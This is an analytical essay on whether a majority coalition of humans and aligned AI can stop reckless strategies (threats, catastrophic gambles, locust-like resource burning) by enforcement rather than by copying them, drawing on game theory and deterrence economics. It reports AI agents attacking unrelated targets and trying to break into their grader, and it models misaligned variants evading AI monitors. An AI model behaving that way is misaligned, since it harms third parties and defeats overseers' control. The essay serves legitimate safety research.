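# Stopping reckless strategies by enforcement instead of copying them

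## Strategies that a careful side cannot copy

A reckless strategy is a way of gaining influence that works only for an actor indifferent to the damage it risks or causes. Such an actor can threaten a catastrophe, strip a resource that everyone depends on, or gamble with everyone's survival. AI safety researchers worry about these strategies because a future AI system might have goals that don't depend on human survival, and because a careless company or state with powerful AI could behave similarly. The usual hope is that an aligned coalition would oppose these strategies. It would consist of people and AI systems that do what those people want, acting together and holding most of the world's resources. But the people in the coalition have to live in the world they are competing over, so they can't make some of the moves their rivals can.

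AI alignment is the task of building AI systems that pursue what their users want. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Paul Christiano described an aligned AI as one "trying to do what you want it to do". An unaligned AI pursues some other goal, and may do so with great skill.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers how much of the future a few misaligned AI systems would end up with if alignment worked for most systems. He gives an optimistic answer, then looks for flaws in it.

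### One per cent against ninety-nine

In Christiano's opening case, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Humans would like at least 99% of the universe's resources to go, on average, to things that humans value, but a head start alone does not secure this. The undated essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares the situation to two investment funds, one that doubles its money every year and one that triples it. Even if the slower fund started with 99 times as much money, the faster one would overtake it within twelve years.

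The reply is an argument from symmetry. If humans divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI, and each group does whatever the AI does, then each group should end up with as much as the AI, leaving humans with 99% of the total. Christiano takes this argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it for majority coalitions in games where the players' shares always add up to the same total.

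Outside such games, the argument also needs what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption: whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory. The humans don't have to spy on the rival, because their own AI systems, if as capable as the rival, can work out an equally good plan.

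Flexible influence means resources and power that their holder can decide how to use later. Christiano defines it this way because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips (the stock example of a pointless goal) already knows what it wants and can pursue it directly, while humans need money, land, energy and computers that will still be useful once they have decided.

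This difference does not matter for most ways of getting rich, because they work regardless of what the money is for. An aligned AI can follow the same business plan as an unaligned one, Christiano writes, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". Humans can also copy some plans that seem to favour one side. If an unaligned AI prefers to trade with partners who share its values, humans can do the same, and they have more such partners to choose from. Other cases are less clear. In a parliament with obscure rules, one faction may have a manoeuvre that no other faction can use, and the only remedy may be to set up a different parliament.

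Christiano concedes that there is no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default, lists eleven ways it could fail, and concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to reason with. In the failure he considers most important, nobody can build aligned AI, so humans have no AI of their own to do the copying. Three of the other failures are possible even when alignment succeeds, and in each the rival gains by being willing to do harm.

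### Threats, gambles and ruthlessness

The clearest example is a threat. Suppose 99% of the world's agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% announce that they will destroy the world unless they get an even split. If the majority believes them, it is better off giving up half than losing everything. The majority cannot use the same strategy, so the 1% may end up with half the world. Of the three failures, this one troubles Christiano most. He has no strong view of how severe it is, but "could imagine it being a big deal".

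Reckless actors, in Christiano's sense, do not care whether the world is destroyed, so they can use methods that are productive but risky. They need no demand and no victim to bargain with. For example, a technology might make its owner much richer but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone. If only the rival uses it, the world has a 99% chance of surviving. If the 99 human groups also use it to keep pace with the rival, as the symmetry argument requires, the world faces a hundred gambles. If these are independent, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

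AI development is a less extreme example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls it reckless to build AI too fast and argues that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He runs Anthropic, one of the companies in that race. His main example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is his own judgement, and he could benefit if competitors slowed down, though he also reports milder incidents at Anthropic. Even if the forecast is wrong, a developer that ignores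 this kind of risk can skip the checks and release its model sooner, and a careful developer can keep up only by ignoring the risk too.

Christiano thought in 2019 that recklessness "isn't a big deal", because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone than are careless, but he didn't think the difference was large enough to make accidents the greater danger. He added that this was a contingent fact about technology and that he could easily be wrong even then. His estimate looks weaker now, since the 2026 attacks were an accident from the developer's point of view and came from a technology that barely existed when he wrote. The estimate also concerns only whether extinction is likelier to come from malice or accident, which has little bearing on how much influence a reckless actor gains when a gamble succeeds.

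The last of the three, ruthless acquisition, appears in Christiano's list under "Other preferences". People care about more than their influence over the distant future. If an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends everything on that influence while humans spend a tenth of what they have, the AI could end up with something like 10% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might even reverse by taxing savers. Scruples are harder to deal with, because people care how they acquire things as well as how much, and an agent that doesn't care how could pull ahead.

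The same reasoning applies to shared resources, where the scruple is about leaving something behind. Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, describes "locust-like" value systems, whose only goal is to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for some purpose, even for making paperclips, would find this absurd. A fishing fleet does the same on a smaller scale when it empties the sea to pay for more boats.

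The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes competition with locusts from an ordinary wasteful race. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement to disarm would benefit both, even if it is hard to reach. A locust likes burning resources, so it would gain nothing from agreeing to stop.

Christiano doubts that ruthlessness will matter much "quantitatively", because he expects most human scruples to be compatible with defending oneself and gathering resources, though he is not confident of this. His estimate also applies poorly to shared resources, since a later victory cannot restore a resource that someone has burned. Carlsmith admits that the locust is a slightly unfair example, because he chose the one rival for whom waste is the goal, and real competition may never produce such a rival. One reader of the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage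 in space at about 80%, and inferred that ignoring locusts altogether would reduce the future's expected value by roughly a fifth. Carlsmith still worries that competition favors locust-like agents, because agents that come to want growth for its own sake tend to outgrow the rest.

### Matching and suppression

A coalition facing any of these strategies can either match the rival by adopting the strategy itself or suppress the strategy by making it impossible or unprofitable. Suppression and enforcement mean the same thing here. The strategy-stealing assumption is only about matching.

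Matching works worst against the threat. Christiano says only that the majority cannot copy this strategy, but arithmetic shows why. Suppose the majority responds by threatening to destroy the world unless the 1% surrender their share. Assume that each side values the world in proportion to its share, that a destroyed world is worth nothing to either, and that either side carries out its threat if refused. The minority risks its 1% to end up with 50%, so its threat is worth making if the majority gives in more than one time in 50. The majority risks its 99% to end up with 100%, so its threat is worth making only if the minority gives in more than 99 times in 100. If the minority does not care whether the world survives, the majority's threat gives it no reason to give in.

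Dividing the majority into 99 groups, which worked well for bank accounts, makes matters worse here. The groups cannot each hold out for half the world, and any group that tried would be threatening the other 98 as well as the rival. The symmetry argument assumed that the players were dividing a fixed total, so it does not apply when one of them can destroy that total.

The majority might threaten something narrower, such as seizing the minority's property if it builds a doomsday weapon. That is sensible, but it is a penalty, which makes it a form of suppression rather than matching. Taking the weapon away before anyone can make demands with it is also suppression.

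Matching reckless strategies can also damage the coalition from within. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an aligned AI is not guaranteed to stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. A model in Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives one mechanism. In this model, each AI variant spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves humans a share of its resources, while a misaligned variant leaves them nothing and therefore grows faster. The aligned variant could match that growth only by leaving humans nothing too, which would make it misaligned.

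In the model, suppression protects the aligned variant. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σq on average. The aligned variant leaves a fraction x of its resources to humans and keeps 1 − x. The misaligned variant spreads if σq is smaller than x. For example, if aligned systems leave humans a tenth of their resources and monitors catch half of the offenders, the monitors must confiscate at least a fifth of each offender's resources to stop them from spreading.

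The result changes if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because detection then gets worse as misaligned variants spread among them. Suppose monitors would catch 80% of offenders in a fully aligned population and confiscate half of what each one holds. Misaligned variants then die out if they make up less than 75% of the population and take over if they make up more. These results depend on Mohseni's unproven assumption that variants that keep more resources spread faster, but they are a rare case of someone specifying how much enforcement would be enough.

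Near the end of his post, Christiano observes that a large coalition need not rely on copying, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". He does not develop the remark, and ends by suggesting that technical solutions or some kind of coordination might deal with the failures he has listed. In an earlier passage on scruples, he more bluntly makes an exception for the case where the majority can agree to "crush anyone unscrupulous", but he does not explain how the majority would reach that agreement or find the people to be crushed.

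Others have since proposed parts of an answer. Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside each leading AI company, that companies in democracies then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments try to extend the arrangement to authoritarian states. Anthropic has committed to the first step and wants governments to require its competitors to do the same. Amodei (2026) writes in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A reckless developer would not be willing, so it would have to be required to.

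Carlsmith goes further and considers how such requirements could grow into bans on creating agents with certain values, and enforced limits on reproduction, technical progress, military power and expansion into space. He finds this list frightening. He points out that people who call for such control tend to picture the best version of it, but may get a totalitarian one, or a stagnant one in which nobody learns anything new. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of it, at least against locusts. If the coalition cannot copy its reckless rivals, can it get back to its 99% by stopping them, and what would it have to give up to do so?

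## The argument that a majority can stop what it will not copy

Christiano's remark that a majority can simply stop a minority leaves most of the argument unstated. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. The coalition has more usable power than the reckless actors.
2. It can see the strategy coming.
3. It can stop the strategy in time.
4. Its members agree to act and to share the cost.
5. Enforcement costs less than the strategy would take.
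6. Enforcing does not turn the coalition into something its members would reject.

If all six hold, the coalition can keep roughly the share of the future it started with, without making threats or taking gambles of its own. But the argument needs all six at once, and six independent premises that are each 90% likely will all be true only about 53% of the time. These six are not really independent, though, since a coalition that sees a strategy ten years ahead also has ten years to agree on a response, and can choose a less demanding one.

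### What the premises require

A coalition's usable power is the power it can apply to a strategy without wrecking what it wants to protect. Wealth is a poor measure of it. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could turn on Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence. He suggests that a coalition with 5% of world output might similarly have significant leverage over the other 95%. A majority that owns nearly everything can still be unable to act against a minority if that minority has a weapon the majority can neither seize nor survive.

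The coalition also needs warning, or it will discover the strategy only from its results. A fishing fleet that is emptying the sea is easy to spot, but a gamble with a new technology is harder to recognise. If the gamble works, it looks like ordinary success, and if it fails, there may be nobody left to learn from it.

Even with warning, the coalition may be too slow. Defenders have to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes (2022) raises similar worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all the work humans can. He argues that well-behaved AGIs would often fail to protect the world from out-of-control ones, because attack may be easier than defence,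 people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. The only defence that works may be to prevent the bad systems from existing.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. That leaves him with extreme options: forcibly preventing everyone from building AGI, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept correction from people. His pessimism is most convincing if a single escaped system could do irreparable damage within days. The defenders might have decades to respond to a rival that merely grows faster than the coalition.

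A coalition that holds 99% of the world's resources on paper may still fail to stop a reckless strategy if its members can't agree to act. Enforcement protects every member, including those who don't contribute to it, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act. A rival can also win over a few members by offering them better terms than the coalition does.

The value of enforcement depends on the strategy it would stop. If a rival credibly threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, a coalition with 99% of the world's resources loses 49 percentage points by giving in, so it would do better to spend anything less than that on prevention. A single gamble with a 1% chance of killing everyone loses the coalition, on average, about 1% of what it has. Spending 5% would be too much to prevent one such gamble, but well worth it to prevent a hundred. This arithmetic counts only resources,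 and most people would give up more than that to stay alive. It should also include the chance that enforcement triggers the disaster, for example because a cornered rival carries out its threat.

The sixth premise can fail even when enforcement works. Surveillance and force that can stop a reckless project can stop a legitimate one too. In his talk, Carlsmith compares this kind of control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The AGIs that Byrnes mentions raise the same worry. A coalition that relied on an AGI guardian it could not correct might be safe from reckless rivals but unable to change course if it came to disagree with what the guardian did.

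### What a majority can guarantee by copying

Enforcement only has to cover the strategies that the coalition can't copy, so it matters how far copying can go. Jessica Taylor's theorems, the source of Christiano's symmetry argument, give an exact answer for symmetric unit-sum games. In these games, each player chooses an action from the same list, and a rule divides a prize among the players based on their actions. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1. The rule may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric if it doesn't matter who takes which action, so two players who swap actions also swap shares.

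Taylor first shows that a minority cannot count on getting much. Consider a game with a hundred possible actions, in which the players who choose the most popular action split the prize. A majority can pick an action at random and have all its members take it. Each outsider then has a 1% chance of picking the same action, and the outsiders together can expect at most 1% of the prize. Adding more actions brings their expected share as close to zero as you like.

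Her second theorem concerns a coalition that has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, and knows how the other players choose their actions. Such a coalition can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. For example, a coalition with 99% of the players (k = 100) can secure an expected share of at least 99%.

To prove this, Taylor divides the coalition into k − 1 blocs, each as large as the rival group. Any players left over can do what they like. Each bloc chooses its actions by the same random procedure as the rival, independently of the other blocs. The rules treat all k groups alike, so they all have the same expected share. Since all the shares add up to 1, the rival's expected share is at most 1/k, and the coalition gets the rest.

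The coalition needs to know how likely the rival is to pick each action, but not which one it will pick. It also needs no better coordination than the rival has, because players only have to coordinate within their own bloc. Taylor's main reservation is that real opportunities depend on a player's situation. An "action" therefore has to mean a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan, and it isn't obvious how to copy that from someone else.

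A majority can also get less than its proportional share. A reply to Taylor's post describes a game in which five players each choose red or blue. The players who chose the less popular colour win, and each loser pays a dollar into a pot that the winners split. Suppose three players form a coalition against the other two, who choose different colours. If all three choose blue, the pair's red player collects four dollars and its blue player loses one, so the pair ends up three dollars ahead. If two choose blue and one chooses red, the pair ends up fifty cents ahead. The three lose money whatever they do, even if they see the pair's choices first.

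If we rescale the payoffs into shares of a fixed prize, the coalition has 60% of the players and gets at most 50% of the prize. That is exactly what Taylor's theorem guarantees when k is 2, so no stronger general guarantee is possible. The coalition falls short because three players don't divide evenly into pairs, and the one left over loses out to everyone else. This matters much less for a large majority. In a version of the game with 97 players against three, the three get 3.03% of the prize instead of 3%.

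The five-player game also shows how a majority might break up. Two of its three members can choose different colours and share their winnings, so that the third loses whichever colour it picks. A real coalition could break up similarly if some of its members would gain more by joining in the minority's strategy than by opposing it.

A different problem arises if some action can destroy the prize, because the shares then don't always add up to 1. Copying still gives every group the same expected share, but that share is smaller. In the earlier example of a hundred gambles, which the world survives about 37% of the time, the 99 human groups together can expect only about 36% of the original prize.

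Enforcement can restore the unit-sum condition by making the destructive action unavailable. The ban has to apply to the coalition's own members as well, because their gambles are as dangerous as the rival's. Once nobody can destroy the prize, the coalition can deal with every other strategy by copying it. This holds even if enforcement uses up a fixed share of the prize. If that share is 5%, the coalition can still guarantee itself 99% of the remaining 95%, or about 94% of the original.

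### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits for two of the failures on his list, thinks AI safety researchers take strategy stealing too seriously, given that technological races are obviously not zero-sum (a zero-sum game is a unit-sum game with payoffs shifted to add up to zero). Dai illustrates the problem with a game between two players, A and B, at most one of whom can win. A gets 3 if it wins, 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose. B gets 3 if it wins and 0 otherwise. So A, unlike B, has a stake in the world surviving even if it loses.

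A moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both players lose. If A passes, B has the same options, with B getting the 60% chance of winning if it presses the button. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

B would press the button, because 60% is better than 50%. A can predict this, so it expects 1.2 from passing (a 60% chance of getting 2). A would get 1.8 on average by pressing the button itself and 2 by surrendering, so it surrenders. Nobody takes the risky action and nothing is destroyed, but the reckless player gets everything it wanted.

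Dai's game doesn't include enforcement, but we can calculate what enforcement would be worth. If A could disable B's button, A would pass, the game would be decided at even odds, and A would expect 2.5 instead of 2. Disabling the button is therefore worth up to 0.5 to A. If the attempt might fail, A should pass and try it only if it works more than about 62% of the time, and otherwise surrender.

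In the discussion under Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that solving alignment would remove most of the problem. People who care mainly about the long-run future care mostly about long-run resources, and Greenblatt thinks competition over these would be close to unit-sum, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical process in which a small region of space falls into a lower-energy state and the change spreads outward, destroying everything it reaches.

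Dai sees more exceptions than that. Competitors might waste resources in a race to settle space, and wars might destroy large parts of what they are fighting over. Even without a war, the less altruistic side could threaten mutual destruction. Greenblatt replies that he expects little waste, because a tiny fraction of the available resources could launch an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed. He also expects negotiation to be fairly easy, since few actors are likely to have strongly locust-like values. He says he hasn't looked into the question seriously.

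Dai's answer about negotiation seems right. Negotiation is easy in the button game too, and the outcome is efficient in that no other would be better for both players. The cautious player still does badly because it has more to lose if the talks fail.

The disagreement about waste is harder to settle. In Dai's model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of its resources and wins a share of the new galaxy in proportion to how much it burned. In equilibrium, each player burns half of what it has and ends up with three quarters of a galaxy. Each could have had a whole galaxy if they had agreed not to race.

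The model assumes that a player who burns more always wins more. Another participant doubts this, because a probe already close to the speed of light gains little speed from extra energy. Dai accepts the point about speed but suggests a player could still gain by sending more ships, including warships.

Greenblatt may be right that most competition would be close to unit-sum if alignment were solved. But a single exception can give a reckless actor bargaining power, as the button does for B, so the coalition would still need a way to deal with the exceptions.

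### When enforcement makes things worse

A rival can also overtake the coalition without threatening anyone. Suppose reckless actors start with 1% of the world's resources and grow by 20% a year because they cut corners, while the coalition grows by 15%. The two sides have equal resources after t years, when 99 × (1.15/1.20)^t = 1, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.15), or about 108 years.

Suppose the coalition gives up one percentage point of growth to run an enforcement system. If the system achieves nothing, the rival catches up after about 90 years instead of 108. The table shows what happens if the system slows the rival.

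| Enforcement | Coalition's growth | Rival's growth | Years until level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 20% | 108 |
| Has no effect on the rival | 14% | 20% | 90 |
| Slows the rival by one point | 14% | 19% | 107 |
| Slows the rival by three points | 14% | 17% | 177 |
| Slows the rival by six points | 14% | 14% | Never |

Partial enforcement helps only if it slows the rival more than it slows the coalition. Here the rival has to lose about 1.04 points for every point the coalition loses, because a point matters slightly more to the side that is growing more slowly.

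One-off losses matter less than lasting ones, for both the rival and the coalition. If the coalition confiscated half of the rival's resources once and then left it alone, it would gain only about 16 years. Spending a tenth of the coalition's own resources once would bring the date forward by about two and a half years.

The example also shows how long the coalition would have the power to act. The rival would have only about 8% of the total after 50 years and would reach 15% after about 67. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and from being politically marginal to a leading position. A coalition that waits until its rival looks dangerous may therefore have given up most of its advantage. It would have less time if growth were faster, as in the earlier case of the two investment funds.

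These figures leave out the damage cutting corners might do along the way. If the rival's methods carried a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, the world would have about a one in three chance of surviving the 108 years. The coalition would then have a reason to intervene even if it did not mind being overtaken.

### Whether enforcement has to cover the whole world

The growth example treats the coalition as a single actor with one policy. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that only such an actor could stop reckless strategies in the long run. He imagines a future in which people can upload their minds to computers and copy them. The most productive uploads might be the ones that give up everything we value. They might work without pause, or outsource so much of their thinking to specialised modules that no conscious being remains. Bostrom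 calls those who stay conscious and enjoy things like friendship, art and play for their own sake "eudaemonic agents". If these traits make them less efficient, they will lose ground even if they start out as the majority.

The eudaemonic agents might survive in the same numbers while controlling a shrinking fraction of the world's wealth. Bostrom would still consider this a disaster, because their competitors would use up resources that could have gone to something better.

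Bostrom doesn't think society could solve the problem just by preventing such competitors from arising. Some people alive today would happily give up leisure or make many copies of themselves to get ahead. New variants could also come from ordinary growth and learning, and a society that wanted to rule them out completely might have to ban all experimentation. He prefers to change which ways of life succeed, by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. A tax does less harm than a ban because it lets outsourcing continue where it is most useful. In the growth example, a tax that slowed the rival by six points and the coalition by one would keep the shares at 99 to 1 indefinitely, and the coalition could still trade with the rival.

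Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value a eudaemonic future could secure it by paying for it themselves, without a tax. The more productive agents might become powerful enough to take other people's property or influence governments in their own favour. The values of the eudaemonic agents or their descendants might change. And because a good future benefits everyone who wants one, each person can leave it to others to pay.

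A country that imposed the tax alone would be less productive than countries that didn't, so competition would favour the others. The country might even abolish the tax before falling behind, because it could foresee this. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. These would carry very different risks of tyranny. The argument is conditional, because Bostrom doesn't claim that evolution will go this way by default, only that we have no strong reason to believe it won't.

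Assadi considers a broader problem he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over land.

He finds three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but harmful, and so could separate states that coordinated strongly. The third condition, which does not require a singleton, is a defensive advantage strong enough to let a group ignore its competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands, for example, kept their way of life as long as farming societies had no ships that could reach them.

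If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who put these at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi wants to show that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence, and he doesn't argue for particular numbers. If the three probabilities were equal, for instance, each would have to be about 21% or less for their product to fall below 1%.

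He is also cautious about trying to prevent it. A world government would increase the risk of global tyranny. And if competition has shaped history more than deliberate choices have, people should be sceptical of their ability to change its course by choosing well.

A defensive advantage would help against some reckless strategies more than others. It would let the coalition keep what it already has, but a faster rival could still take resources that nobody owns yet. The advantage would also do little against an actor that can destroy everything from within its own territory.

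Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion to Bostrom's, but mainly about the locusts, since he is optimistic that coordination can prevent many other wasteful races. In the discussion after his talk, a listener suggested allowing every value system except locust-like ones. Carlsmith agreed that it would help if only a narrow range of values had to be kept from gaining power, but said one would first have to go through all the other ways copying can fail.

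Another listener pointed out that the first locusts would probably be only partly locust-like. Carlsmith replied that the same constraints would apply to actors with any degree of locust-like values. Covering them all makes a narrow ban harder to write, since many companies and states already pursue growth partly for its own sake. He also mentioned that an actor can gain an advantage by being careless or mistaken, without having unusual values. A ban on certain values would miss such actors, so the coalition would have to regulate what they do.

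Carlsmith is unsure whether this kind of control is possible. The coalition would need to foresee conflicts among its own members and keep its values from drifting while still letting them grow. It might also meet an alien civilisation that had never restrained competition, and lose to it. He thinks this is unlikely because he guesses that life is very rare.

In written replies to the talk, some commenters suggest that enforcement would have to be more extensive than Carlsmith proposes. One points out that if vacuum decay is possible, an actor with very few resources could destroy everything unless everywhere is policed. This commenter puts the chance that someone in our universe could trigger vacuum decay at around 40%, based on reports from better-informed people. If this is right, even a 99% majority may not have enough usable power. Another commenter argues that a strong defensive advantage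 could be harmful, because nobody could intervene if a distant settlement began causing large-scale suffering.

A race to launch space probes would make both problems worse. It would favour those who spend the least time thinking about what they are doing, and might be impossible to undo. The coalition might therefore need its rules and a way to enforce them in place before the first probes leave.

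## Dangerous gambles: why penalties fail and prevention is needed

Most rules work by punishing people who break them. Drivers keep roughly to the speed limit because they don't want a fine, so nobody has to stop them from speeding. A coalition would prefer to enforce its rules this way, since it takes fewer resources and is less intrusive than physically stopping every offence. But penalties work badly against actors who gamble with everyone's survival, because they can gain far more than any penalty could take from them.

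### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People offend if they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money for something else. Suppose an offence brings a gain Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the penalty is worth f in money. The offender's expected utility is

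p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U measures how much the offender values each outcome. For someone who cares only about average winnings and would otherwise gain nothing, this comes to Y − pf, so the penalty deters when pf is greater than Y. If a fraud brings in £1,000 and one fraudster in four is convicted, the fine has to be above £4,000.

Becker points out that a government could reduce crime "almost at will" by making conviction nearly certain and the penalty larger than the gain. Governments don't do this because police, courts and prisons are expensive. He looks for the policy that minimises the combined cost of crime and of fighting it, which usually leaves some crime unpunished. This approach makes sense for burglary, but society could tolerate very few acts that might kill everyone.

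The formula also implies that the government can save money by catching far fewer people and fining them more. A 1% chance of a £100,000 fine deters this kind of offender as well as a certain fine of £1,000. Becker notes that this works less well on people who enjoy risk, because they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. Early studies of seven types of serious crime in the United States suggested that most offenders were like this. A more basic problem is that the offender may be unable to pay a £100,000 fine.

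*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when people can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because that is all they can lose. One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, and a $2 million safety system would reduce its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The system would prevent $50 million of damage on average but save the company only $500,000 in expected liability, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. The company may also build a plant it would not have built if it had to bear the full risk.

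An actor that gambles for control of the world has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it holds 1 unit of resources and everyone else holds 99. It has a plan that wins the other 99 units unless the coalition catches it, in which case it loses its 1 unit. If the chance of capture is q, it expects to gain

99(1 − q) − q = 99 − 100q,

which is positive unless q is above 99%. Even with a 98% chance of capture, the actor would double its holdings on average. In general, deterring an actor that has a share s of the world's resources and gambles for the rest takes a chance of capture above 1 − s. The smallest actors are therefore the hardest to deter.

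Some actors would be easier to deter. If having a hundred times as many resources were only ten times as good for the actor, a chance of capture above 90% would deter it. If the actor valued its freedom as much as the 99 units, the threat of prison would lower the threshold to about 50%. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for this reason, although they are expensive to impose.

The plan might also fail without interference. Suppose it has a 10% chance of working and otherwise destroys everything, including the actor's own unit. The threshold is then 90%. But the calculation leaves out the other 99 units that would be destroyed, because the actor doesn't care about them.

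If the gamble kills everyone, no court will be left to punish anyone. Any penalty has to be for the attempt, which means catching the actor early, when the coalition can also stop the attempt. A 98% chance of capture would not deter the actor in the example, but it would still prevent 98 attempts out of 100. Stopping an act before it does harm, whether or not the actor fears a penalty, is called interdiction.

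### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if many people could cause such disasters. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

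To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in the 1930s how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could hardly persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and someone else would eventually find the secret. Governments could not remove glass, metal and batteries from everyday life. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks this was luck, since nobody could have known beforehand how difficult a bomb would be to make.

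He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

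The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world works now, and it has three features. First, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing. Second, countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when they think their vital security interests are at stake. Third, the world has many actors with a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

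He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the disaster happens | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Many people can cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to | Preventive policing |
| 2a | A safe nuclear first strike | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Global governance |
| 2b | A much worse form of global warming | Very many actors each gain by doing a little damage | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
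| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | People use a technology without realising how dangerous it is | More caution, if others don't then rush ahead |

Type 2a includes gambles by people who dread losing them. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had shown a 1% chance of killing everyone and settling the question would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the American bomb project would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could put a leading developer in the same position.

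### Whether anyone would do it

Deterrence fails most completely against the "apocalyptic residual", people who, in Becker's terms, value destruction more than anything a court could take from them. Bostrom considers deterrence inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught. He finds it plausible that the apocalyptic residual includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, but he doesn't derive the figure from data.

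One objection is that very few people want to destroy civilisation. Most terrorists and extortionists want something else, and a government can sometimes bargain with them or threaten what they value. The few who want destruction for its own sake may be too isolated or disorganised to bring it about. Bostrom cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda as counterexamples. Both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

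The number of such people the world can tolerate depends on the technology. Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

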